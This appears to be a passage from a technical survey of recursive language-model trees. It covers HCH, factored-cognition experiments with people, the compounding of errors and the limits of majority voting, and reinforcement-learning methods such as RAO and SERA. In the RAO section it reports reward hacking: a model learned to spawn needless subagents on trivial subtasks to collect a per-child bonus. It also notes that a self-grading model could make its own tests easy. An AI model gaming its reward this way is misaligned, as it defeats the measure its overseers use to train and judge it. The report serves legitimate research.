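A program can also pass a variable instead of text. An RLM could use code at the root to select the March records and give each child only those, so no child would need to know the date. The pointers in strong HCH serve the same purpose. However, a mistake in the selection would affect every branch, and many conditions are hard to express in code. The child also has to look at the data. DeepSeek apparently failed to do this when it gave Wang the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

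Pointers can also help when results pass back up the tree. If the root can open the grandchildren's records, it can write its answer from them, as in Liu's more successful chain, but it then has to do much of the reading that the tree was supposed to spare it.

Finally, children could ask their parents for missing details, though this requires extra calls and waiting. A child must first notice that something is missing, and "How many repairs do the north bookings show?" looks complete. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, found that the agents seldom asked for clarification when the limits on their work were unclear, and estimated only limited gains in compliance. It recommends stating such limits before delegating.

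### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested short, isolated turns with people before language models could do this kind of work. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before passing a shared document and the code to someone new. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

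The longest chain, with 41 players, failed, probably because of a one-line bug. The bug survived to the end because nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

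The low success rate is hard to interpret. The turns took 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains may have stopped too early. The players also had little practice, and the experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment supported no firm conclusion about splitting up problems in general.

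Each player in a relay inherits everything that came before, so a relay isn't a tree. In 2019 Ought ran tree-shaped experiments with a web app called Mosaic, in which people saw only their own subquestion. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes Mosaic as a prototype that also supported pointers.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together judge a claim about a film review. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

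With no evidence, accuracy was 55%. It rose to 65% (33 of 51) when judges saw the main claim with quotations, and to 69% (34 of 49) when the expert split the argument into subclaims. Ought calls these depth 1 and depth 2 because it counts levels of evidence below the claim, not levels of calls. With samples this small, the extra level made no measurable difference. Ought also chose the scoring thresholds afterwards, separately for each condition, and found that the results depended heavily on them.

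The errors are more informative than the scores because they show what short quotations leave out. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations for it called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounded convincing. The rest of the review made clear that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but no short quotation conveyed that. Some true claims failed similarly because their evidence was spread over whole paragraphs.

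### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that such failures were predictable. Wentworth was criticizing problem factorization, which means splitting a problem into parts for separate people or models to solve. Wentworth cited a relay player who said that most of the notes were useless until someone ignored them and solved the puzzle alone. But Goldhaber and Evans describe at least one puzzle that players solved by quickly building on each other's work.

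Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects the two together to write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. Companies have strong reasons to solve this problem but mostly haven't. Since the nodes in HCH imitate people, Wentworth expects them to fail in the same way. Factorization works in some places, such as production lines, but an alignment method would have to split almost any problem it met, and a single problem it couldn't split could ruin the result.

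An engineer supported this from experience. A team of ten can design something that no member could design alone, but only if its members constantly explain things to each other. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, but nobody will suggest it if only a laser specialist sees the problem. The engineer thought that replacing the ten people with 100 who each have a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

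One reply was that companies suffer from conflicts of interest, which copies of one person would largely avoid. Wentworth answered that startups of about 20 people who shared a goal still had plenty of coordination problems. The missing date supports Wentworth, because every part of the bicycle tree had the same single goal of getting the total right.

Another reply was that HCH has far more labour than any human organization. With two subquestions per node, 100 levels give about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, so HCH can use any number of coordinators, while companies have to limit how many they use. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and saw no reason to expect this trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

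Adding nodes helps with context loss only where the needed information is still available. Nodes below the question about the north bookings cannot recover a date that never reached them, however many there are. The north child could instead have ten copies check its draft for omissions before sending it. Those checkers would need the child's own question as well as the draft, and a problem with many scattered conditions might not fit in one checker's context.

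Some defenders thought the human tests were too small to count against HCH. Before the first relay game, one had predicted that a hard puzzle would take the group more than 50 times as long as one person, and that a player might solve an easier one by ignoring the notes. This commenter would have been much more optimistic with 30-minute turns. But if HCH's supporters expect small groups to fail, researchers can't easily use such experiments to distinguish a sound proposal from a hopeless one.

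Wentworth did accept one difference from human organizations, which is that every node can run the same model. Designers therefore need to work out a good method of writing and answering subquestions only once, whereas a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth replied that if the case for HCH rests on this advantage, proposals should make it central and researchers should give high priority to testing it on people.

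## How errors combine on the way up

A tree can give a wrong answer even when every node has all the information it needs, because models make mistakes and each parent builds on its children's answers.

### Three kinds of error

The charity in the bicycle example repaired 23 bicycles at the north workshop in March and 19 at the south. Suppose every question now includes the date. The root's total can still go wrong in three ways:

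- A child's answer is wrong. The north child reports 22 instead of 23.
- The parent combines right answers wrongly. The root receives 23 and 19 but adds them up to 32.
- The parts don't add up to the question. The charity also has a repair van that fixed five bicycles, but the root asks only about the workshops. Both answers and the addition are correct, yet the total should be 47.

Asking a child call the same question again catches some of its errors, and doing the addition in ordinary code prevents arithmetic mistakes. Neither helps with the van, because repeated answers about the workshops would all agree.

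Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the same errors in systems that cut a long document into chunks, question a model about each chunk, and have another call combine the answers. They write the share of the ideal score that a system keeps as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregation) × ρ(model)

The task factor is the share of the ideal score that the best possible combiner could reach with the best possible answers about each chunk. The aggregation factor compares the real combiner with the best possible one, and the model factor measures the loss when real answers replace the best possible ones. The factors multiply, so if each is 0.9, the system keeps about 0.73 of the ideal score.

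One task was to find a number by its rank in a long list, such as the second-smallest. Suppose the list is split into two chunks, one containing 3 and 8 and the other 5 and 9. The answer is 5, but if each child returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the parent receives 8 and 9 and can't work out 5 from them. A planning model avoided this by having each child return its two smallest numbers.

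### A recursion for accuracy

Suppose every parent has b children, needs all their answers to be right, and then combines them correctly with probability a. If the splits are sound and the errors are independent, the accuracy of a tree of depth n is

pₙ = a × (pₙ₋₁)ᵇ

where p₀ is the accuracy of a leaf, a node at the bottom of the tree. Take b = 3, a = 0.98 and p₀ = 0.95. At depth 1 the accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95³, or about 0.84. Two more levels bring it down to 0.58 and then 0.19.

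At depth 3, the root's answer is right only if all 27 leaves and all 13 combining steps succeed, which has probability 0.95²⁷ × 0.98¹³, or about 0.19. Perfect combining would raise this only to 0.25, so most of the loss in accuracy comes from errors at the leaves.

Parents can keep errors from building up by checking their children's answers. If every parent corrects 80% of its children's mistakes and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, accuracy stays at about 0.95 at every depth.

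*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a related bound: when a result depends on n independent subtasks, it fails at most n times as often as a single subtask. In the example, three leaves raise the failure rate from 5% to 14.3%, a factor of 2.9. The paper compares this bound with measured "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for agents whose results nobody checks and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator.

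*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one amplification factor as a ratio of error rates and another as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in run logs. The measured factor of 17.2 may not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a ratio of error rates can be that high only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time.

The recursion underestimates the success rate on questions that tolerate mistakes. Qwen3-Coder usually makes about 500 sub-calls on OOLONG. If each were right 95% of the time and a run needed all of them to be right, it would succeed about once in 100 billion attempts. But a run can get many labels wrong and still correctly identify the most common category.

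Few researchers have measured how errors grow with the number of children while holding everything else fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the small model Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls when it failed than when it succeeded. This is consistent with errors growing with the number of children, but a model may also make more calls because a question is hard.

### What a majority vote adds

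Now let each parent ask every child question three times and take the majority answer. If the tries are independent and each is right with probability p, at least two are right with probability

v(p) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.95 this is 0.993. Replacing pₙ₋₁ with v(pₙ₋₁) in the recursion gives the figures on the right:

| Depth | Accuracy, single tries | Calls | Accuracy, best of three | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
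| 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 13 | 0.97 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 40 | 0.97 | 820 |

With voting, accuracy levels off at about 0.974 however deep the tree grows. It can't exceed 0.98, because voting doesn't cover the root's own combining step. Voting also triples the number of calls each parent makes, and this compounds at each level, so the bottom of the depth-3 tree has 729 calls instead of 27.

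Voting keeps a deep tree accurate only if its leaves are accurate enough, which in this example means an accuracy of about 0.90. With leaves at 0.85, accuracy falls to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.55 at depths 1, 2 and 3, because each vote removes fewer errors than the next level adds.

### Shared mistakes

Voting over three tries helps only to the extent that they fail on different questions. Suppose 2% of the questions at every level mislead all three tries in the same way, while the other errors remain independent and a single leaf call is still right 95% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.91, 0.89 and 0.86 at the three depths, so it falls with depth again.

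Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent voters, which is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for N voters whose errors have correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand voters are equivalent to about two independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point with the variance of the vote, which never falls below p(1 − p)ρ no matter how many agents take part.

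Measured correlations can be very high. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models and found a correlation of 0.96, which makes three voters equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority vote would have been 64.9% accurate if the models' errors were independent, but it was 59.9% accurate, about the same as a single model.

Stock prices are hard to predict, so the models may have had the same poor evidence. But a similar pattern appeared in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on legal questions with known answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

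Combining different models may reduce errors less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to votes from 28 language models and used it to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one are not equally harmful. Choosing this threshold well can reduce the harm, but even a very large committee will still make some errors when its members' errors tend to coincide.

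HCH is an extreme case of shared error, because its copies might make different slips in arithmetic but would share all their misconceptions. Repeated runs of one language model can be nearly as uniform. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote and ran each prediction five times. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-served group.

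### When another level helps

The recursion so far held leaf accuracy fixed, but splitting is meant to make the leaves easier. An extra level helps if the gain in leaf accuracy is larger than the loss from having more parts and more combining steps.

Let the loss of an answer be L = −ln(accuracy), so that multiplying accuracies means adding losses. If L(T) is the loss on a text of length T, splitting the text into b equal parts changes the loss to b × L(T/b) − ln(a), where a is the accuracy of the combining step. If loss is proportional to length, the parts' losses sum to L(T), so splitting only adds combining errors. If loss is proportional to the square of the length, the parts' losses sum to only L(T)/b.

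Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on the whole text, with three-way splits and a = 0.98 as before:

| Depth | Leaves | Accuracy if loss grows with length | Accuracy if loss grows with length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the best depth is 2. Each leaf is already right 99.4% of the time at that depth, so a third level could make the leaves only slightly more accurate, and it would add nine more combining steps.

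Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with text length, and a weaker model's loss per chunk stays bounded, then beyond some length the weaker model working in chunks outperforms the strong model in a single pass. They tested several models from 2024 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Chunking usually beat a single pass at finding numbers, answering questions and writing summaries. It did badly at naming a hidden speaker in a long dialogue, because the clues were spread across the whole text.

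Very small chunks could also lower scores. On one set of questions about books, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.55 with chunks of 2,000 tokens and 0.63 with chunks of 16,000. This fits the trade-off in the table, although all the systems tested had only one level of splitting. Newer models handle long texts better, so splitting should start to help only at greater lengths.

Xu and colleagues also compared a simple set of prompts with prompts from the planning model, and the planner's prompts did clearly better. They call this a reduction in aggregation errors, but the planner changed the children's instructions as well as the parent's, so the gain may come partly from splitting the task better.

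Leaving the combining to code can also reduce combining errors. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) replaced the programs that an RLM writes for itself with a small library of tested functions for splitting, filtering and combining. The model answers only at the leaves, and the software fixes the depth and the number of calls before the run starts. This version beat the standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks. The gain reached 28.6 points on OOLONG-Pairs, where combining mostly means matching lists.

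The comparison doesn't isolate errors in combining, because the fixed functions also remove coding mistakes such as Qwen3-Coder's syntax errors. Code can also do only some kinds of combining, such as adding up counts, and can't decide which events in ten chapter summaries matter most.

### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) was an early and unusually large test of a tree that combines prose. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire books, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each piece, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, then groups of up to eight, until one summary was left. Most trees had depth 3. Unlike a node in HCH, each call also received earlier summaries from its own level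 so that the model could follow the story.

People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the model's input at that step. Above the bottom level, that input was a set of other summaries. In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 on more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 on more than 15%, but its average was far below that of human writers.

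Whole-book ratings were significantly lower than the ratings for any individual step, which is direct evidence that errors build up. A step that faithfully condenses a mistake from below gets a good rating, and only a reader of the book can see that the result is wrong. Wu and colleagues also found that the summaries a node received got worse higher up the tree. Further training at the bottom level generally improved ratings one level up.

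On full books, a model trained only on the first group of leaves and their parent did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues suspected poor input summaries and noisy human judgments at the higher levels, among other causes, but couldn't explain the drop.

They also measured how much usable information the final combining step lost. A separate model answered questions about stories using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, when given the summaries one level below the root, but 18.5 when given the root's summary. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the root's summary is shorter.

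One leaf call misread a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for "their hand", meaning for a dance. The call received only that passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". A parent call that receives only the summary gets no sign of the error. The model also often gave one character's actions to another, and joining summaries with unclear pronouns probably made this worse. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir also left out the presidency.

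Other failures came from splitting the book into chapters. A slowly developing romance can disappear from the final summary if each sign of it is too minor to include in its chapter's summary. Three separate summaries of each chapter would probably all omit it.

Wu and colleagues thought letting the higher nodes consult the original text would help, but their models' contexts were too short. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried a form of this with Llama 3.1 on recent books averaging 133,000 tokens. In their best version, a program picked important sentences from the book and passed them up the tree alongside the summaries. This raised the 70B model's score from 42.2 to 45.6 on a measure that compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary. Passing up the original sentences instead of the summaries lowered the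 score to 23.5, because they focused on minor details.

Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With ordinary merging, 59.1% of the claims were correct, compared with 72.7% with the added sentences. These percentages would fit summaries with 22 or 44 claims each, so the difference may be as small as three claims. A single call given as much of the book as would fit got 60.0% right, about the same as ordinary merging.

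*BooookScore* (2023) compared merging with a simpler method in which a model reads the chunks in order and updates a running summary. Merged summaries were more coherent, while running summaries kept more detail.

### A million steps without an error

Trees of summaries lose accuracy partly because nobody can check a summary exactly. A solution to the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, can be checked exactly. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

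In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program put both into the next prompt.

For every move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

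pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The effect is dramatic. If a model errs once in 1,000 calls, the 20-disk run turns out as follows:

| Required lead | Chance of error per move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

For the same reliability, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation for a run of s moves grows roughly as s × ln(s). Voting on long stretches of moves would be far less efficient, because with 10,000 moves per call and the same error rate per move, only about one call in 22,000 would get every move right.

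The full run made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues had earlier tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. During the full run, however, mistakes coincided more often than independent errors would have. The error rate rose to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens, so the program discarded long answers and any in the wrong format, which removed some of the shared errors.

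Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In both published examples of wrong answers, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end and missed the small disk on top. It chose the same illegal move each time but described the resulting position differently, so the two wrong votes counted toward different answers.

Giving each move a fresh context also avoids a problem with long runs in one context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models become less accurate as steps accumulate, partly because they make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that recursion limits the spread of errors, because a child's faulty working is discarded when the child returns. A wrong final answer still reaches the parent, but they note that one mistake can also ruin a long line of reasoning in a single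 context, so recursion isn't uniquely fragile.

We can learn little about deep trees from the Hanoi run. A program made more than three million calls directly, so the depth was 1 and the only thing to combine was a list of moves. Nobody had to split the problem, because the strategy in every prompt already determined each move. The full position fitted into a short prompt, so no context was lost, and the program could compare votes by checking whether they were identical. Few questions that people would put to HCH have these properties. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a known plan, which they tested, and having the insight to find one.

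A smaller experiment in their appendix comes closer to HCH. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. A model split each problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine the results, and other calls did the same with the parts, down to a fixed depth limit of 5. Calls voted on the splits, the combined answers and the answers at the bottom, so voting could correct errors in all three. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones, better than a single call on both. Meyerson and colleagues varied only the number of votes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a depth of 5 was better than 1 or 2.

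## Training models to use deeper trees

Scores fell when Wang raised the depth limit to 2, but the models had only a prompt explaining how recursive calls worked, and they might have done better with practice. Gandhi and colleagues gave a model that practice through Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

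The same model acts at every node of an RAO tree, so it has to learn to split large tasks, do small ones, and combine the results. Unlike the nodes in HCH, these nodes don't imitate a person, because the score doesn't depend on whether they work as a person would.

### Scoring each node

The simplest way to score a tree is to check the root's answer and give every node the same score. But then a child that did its part perfectly gets a zero because of a mistake elsewhere. RAO scores each node on its own task and can add a bonus for delegating well:

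reward = own success + λ × (successful children ÷ all children)

Success is 1 or 0, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A node without children gets only the first term. For a node with two children and λ = 0.4, the possible rewards are:

| The node's own task | Both children succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Fails | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed, not their number. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.4 for each successful child. Under that rule, a node that fails its own task but launches ten children that succeed at trivial subtasks gets 4 points, while a node that does its task alone gets 1. The model learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 steps. Training stayed stable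 when the bonus depended on the share of successes.

Even the stable version gives a node a reward of 1.4 instead of 1 if it launches one unnecessary child that succeeds. In the main experiments, Gandhi and colleagues used λ = 0.4 only for the long transcripts of OOLONG-Real, the Dungeons & Dragons half of OOLONG. They set λ to 0 for the other two tests, so a parent gained from its children only if they helped with its own task.

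Training also requires a way to judge whether a child succeeded. In a crafting game, a program can check whether the child made the right items. For transcripts and web research, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge each child's work.

RAO runs eight separate trees for each task and compares every node's reward with the average root reward in the other seven trees. Suppose four of those seven roots succeed, for an average of 0.57, and λ is 0. A successful child then scores 0.43 above the average even if its own root fails, and a failed child scores 0.57 below it even if its own root succeeds.

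Finally, RAO gives each depth the same total weight in training. If every node counted equally, the 100 grandchildren in a ten-way tree of depth 2 would supply 90% of the training signal, and the model would mostly practise small tasks. With RAO's weighting, each of the three depths supplies a third.

Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions on crafting problems of medium difficulty to test these choices. Both made a difference:

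| Training signal | Depths weighted equally | Nodes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each node scored on its own task | 89% | 75% |
| Every node given the root's score | 79% | 61% |

### Recipes inside recipes

In the crafting test, TextCraft-Synth, an agent has to make items from a stock of ingredients. Some ingredients have recipes of their own, whose ingredients may have recipes too. An agent can look up recipes, craft items, or launch a subagent to make something. All agents share one inventory, so a parent can immediately use whatever its subagent makes, and the subagent has to report very little in words.

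Gandhi and colleagues trained a recursive agent and a single agent on medium problems only, then tested both on all three levels. With a context window of 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing, they succeeded at these rates:

| Difficulty | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 87% | 98% |
| Hard | 20% | 88% |

The recursive agent also solved 88% of the hard problems with a window of only 8,000 tokens, while the single agent solved none. On hard problems that both could solve with the larger windows, the recursive agent took more steps on average (694, compared with 252) but finished in 73 seconds instead of 180, because it launched 83.9% of its crafting subagents in parallel.

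It also processed fewer tokens on those problems, about 1.2 million compared with the single agent's 8.6 million. The single agent's input at every step included the whole history of the run, while each subagent had only its own short history. With perfect caching, however, nearly all of the single agent's input would have been cheap cached text, so the costs would differ by less than the token counts.

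More attempts didn't make up for the lack of delegation. Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent up to 25 tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try worked. Its success rate on hard problems rose to 48%, still far below the recursive agent's 88%, and it took about twice as many steps.

During training, trees were limited to a depth of six. On hard test problems, the agent used up to ten levels, so what it had learned still worked in deeper trees than any it had seen in training. This is the clearest case so far of a language model making good use of a deep tree.

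The agent had help choosing the depth, though. The function for looking up a recipe also returned the item's "crafting depth", the number of layers of recipes beneath it. An agent with an ordinary question has no such number. The prompt also strongly recommended delegating intermediate ingredients, encouraged subagents to delegate further, and suggested allowing 8 to 10 steps for each layer.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Unlike the single agent, the recursive agent had fresh contexts, parallel work, separate rewards for subtasks and advice on delegation. An agent limited to depth 1 could have had all of these. Its root could ask one child for each basic component, then ask others to combine the components, and so on until the target was finished. Neither the main results nor the appendix compares trained agents at different depth limits, so nobody knows how much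 of the gain a depth-1 agent would achieve.

### One layer for long transcripts

On OOLONG-Real, the tree stayed shallow. The agents had to answer questions about transcripts of roughly 55,000 to 175,000 tokens, after training with a context limit of 32,000. The scores below are average rewards out of 1:

| Average transcript length | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 tokens | 0.351 | 0.454 |
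| 118,000 tokens | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| 175,000 tokens | 0.129 | 0.249 |
| All | 0.203 | 0.320 |

The trained model had 30 billion parameters and came close to the 0.35 that the much larger GPT-5-mini scored in the original OOLONG tests. Nearly all of its successful runs had a depth of 1, with the root splitting the transcript and each child reading one piece. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that RAO teaches a model to fit its depth to the task.

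But the prompt had already fixed the depth of the tree. It told agents to split any text longer than 32,000 characters into pieces of about that size, and not to use subagents for anything shorter. At four characters per token, a transcript of 175,000 tokens makes about 22 pieces, each short enough that the child is instructed to read it without subagents. An agent that follows these instructions produces a tree of depth 1 with about 22 children, regardless of what it has learned about depth.

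The model had to learn to follow the advice. Between about the 40th and 80th training steps, it briefly switched to printing the whole transcript in the root's context, which overflowed, before going back to splitting.

The single agent scored low because it couldn't fit a whole transcript into its context during training, so it learned to search for keywords and patterns, which was fast but unreliable. The recursive agent's prompt prohibited that shortcut, and the judge failed any subagent that relied on it. Because it read everything, the recursive agent took 14 times as long as the single agent on questions where both scored above zero. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having to read the whole transcript.

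Reading in pieces wasn't enough by itself. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a fixed procedure in which each worker in a series read one piece and passed a summary to the next. This scored only 0.203 with the model trained as a single agent, which hadn't been trained on the procedure. The result supports training a model for the kind of delegation it will use, but it doesn't show that a tree works better than a chain.

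### Chains of web searches

The third test, DeepDive, consists of questions that take several web searches, each depending on what the last one found. The recursive agent correctly answered 20 of 50 test questions (40%), and the single agent answered 12 (24%). The standard error of that 16-point difference is about 9 points, so the evidence is weaker than for crafting.

The depth limit was 4. The recursive agent's trees reached an average maximum depth of 2.9 on questions that both agents solved and 4 on questions that only it solved, so practically every run in the second group must have hit the limit. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the agent uses more computation on harder questions. A higher limit might have helped it more, but they didn't test one.

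The deeper runs may also have succeeded because they searched more, not because the searches were nested. On the questions both agents solved, the recursive agent took 121 steps, compared with 5 for the single agent, and used 28 times as many tokens. It was also about 18 times slower, because only 1.6% of its delegations ran in parallel. A single agent that had learned to keep searching for 121 steps would be a fairer comparison.

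Deep chains also bring back the problem that Richard Kennaway raised about HCH, in which every person passes the question on and nobody does any work. Under the judge's instructions for DeepDive, a node failed if it kept forwarding nearly the whole goal to subagents without dividing it, even if the final answer was correct. The instructions also penalized failed attempts to delegate past the depth limit. Without such rules, rewarding correct answers would not discourage useless levels.

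On easy tasks, delegation made little difference to final performance. When the task was to find a single relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### Training the evaluator and the planner

RAO rewards a node for finishing its subtask, whether or not the subtask was worth creating. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to address this with a method called SERA, described in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. They also retrained RAO under their own conditions, with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a depth limit of 3.

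The untrained model's results support the idea that delegation takes practice. Letting it delegate raised its average success on the crafting test from 23.1% to 26.4%, but lowered its success on the easy problems from 79.4% to 74.2%. After RAO training, the average was 68.9%.

In these runs, RAO solved 70.3% of the hard crafting problems, compared with 88% in the original experiment, and only 3.4% of a new "extreme" set. The lower depth limit may partly explain the lower score on the hard problems, but each agent also had 20 steps instead of 25, and training length may have differed. The context window of about 10,000 tokens probably wasn't the problem, since the original agent did just as well with 8,000.

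The 20-step limit also makes their single agents a poor comparison. These agents solved no hard problems even after training, but Gandhi and colleagues' single agent had needed an average of 252 steps on the hard problems in their comparison. A recursive agent gets another 20 steps with every child it launches, so it can take many more steps in total.

In SERA, a parent writes a rubric before it launches a child. The rubric is a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. After the child finishes, the same model grades the work. If the criteria have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the child scores 1 and 0.5 on them, its reward is 0.85. A child that didn't complete the subtask gets zero. The parent can't change the rubric once the child has started, so it can't tailor the criteria to the result.

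A model that sets and marks its own tests might learn to make them easy. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues have the model attempt the same subtask eight times and use an outside check to see which attempts worked. They then train it to write rubrics that rank the successful attempts above the failed ones.

SERA also rewards each decision to delegate. If the root succeeds, a delegation earns the share of the tree's leaves that lie below it, so a child whose subtree contains four of ten leaves earns its parent 0.4. One weakness is that a root gets the full 1 point for handing its whole task to a single child, because every leaf then lies below that child. Splitting a child's work into more pieces also raises the child's share, even if the extra pieces aren't useful.

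Lyu and colleagues tested the method on crafting and on a set of cooking tasks in which several agents share one kitchen. Agents may have to wait for the only knife, or for someone to open a door. The averages were:

| Method | Crafting | Shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| SERA without rubric training or the delegation reward | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| SERA without the delegation reward | 74.8% | 60.3% |
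| Full SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Training the model to write better rubrics helped on both tests. The delegation reward helped only in the kitchen, mainly on the extreme tasks, where success rose from 5.4% to 22.9%. In the crafting game, the recipes already determine how to divide the work, so the model has little to learn about splitting it, but in the kitchen a bad split can leave two agents waiting for each other.

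Better training raised success on hard tasks while the depth limit stayed at 3. SERA without the delegation reward succeeded on 11.5% of extreme crafting problems, more than three times RAO's rate. The depth limit therefore can't have been the only thing limiting RAO's success.

Lyu and colleagues note that most other work on training models to delegate stays at depth 1. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes several such projects in web research. The projects differ mainly in which agents they train. Kimi K2.5's developers trained the main agent and left its subagents fixed, whereas MATPO and WideSeek-R1 train both together. *From Delegation to Coordination* also trains both, and has a judge decide whether each subagent's report contained useful evidence, so that a subagent with a useless report gets no credit when the team succeeds.

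### Copying a known recursive procedure

Under RAO, the model must discover how to divide a task. Yang and colleagues instead trained models to reproduce every step of recursive algorithms. These experiments accompany their theorems on what deep recursion can compute.

One experiment used satisfiability problems, in which the model has to decide whether a set of variables can be given true and false values that meet a list of conditions. The model learned a standard backtracking method. A node picks a variable and calls a child to solve the problem with that variable set to true. If the child finds no solution, the node calls another child with the variable set to false. Each level fixes one more variable, so a problem with 15 variables can need 15 levels.

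Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters only on easy and medium puzzles, then tested it on 100 puzzles of each difficulty, with conditions written as short stories. It got 98% right on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones. Guessing would get 50% on average and would reach 64% or more only about once in 300 times, so some of what the model learned carried over to hard puzzles.

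Much larger models did worse. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. But the larger models were only prompted, while the small one had trained on thousands of worked steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of learning the right algorithm.

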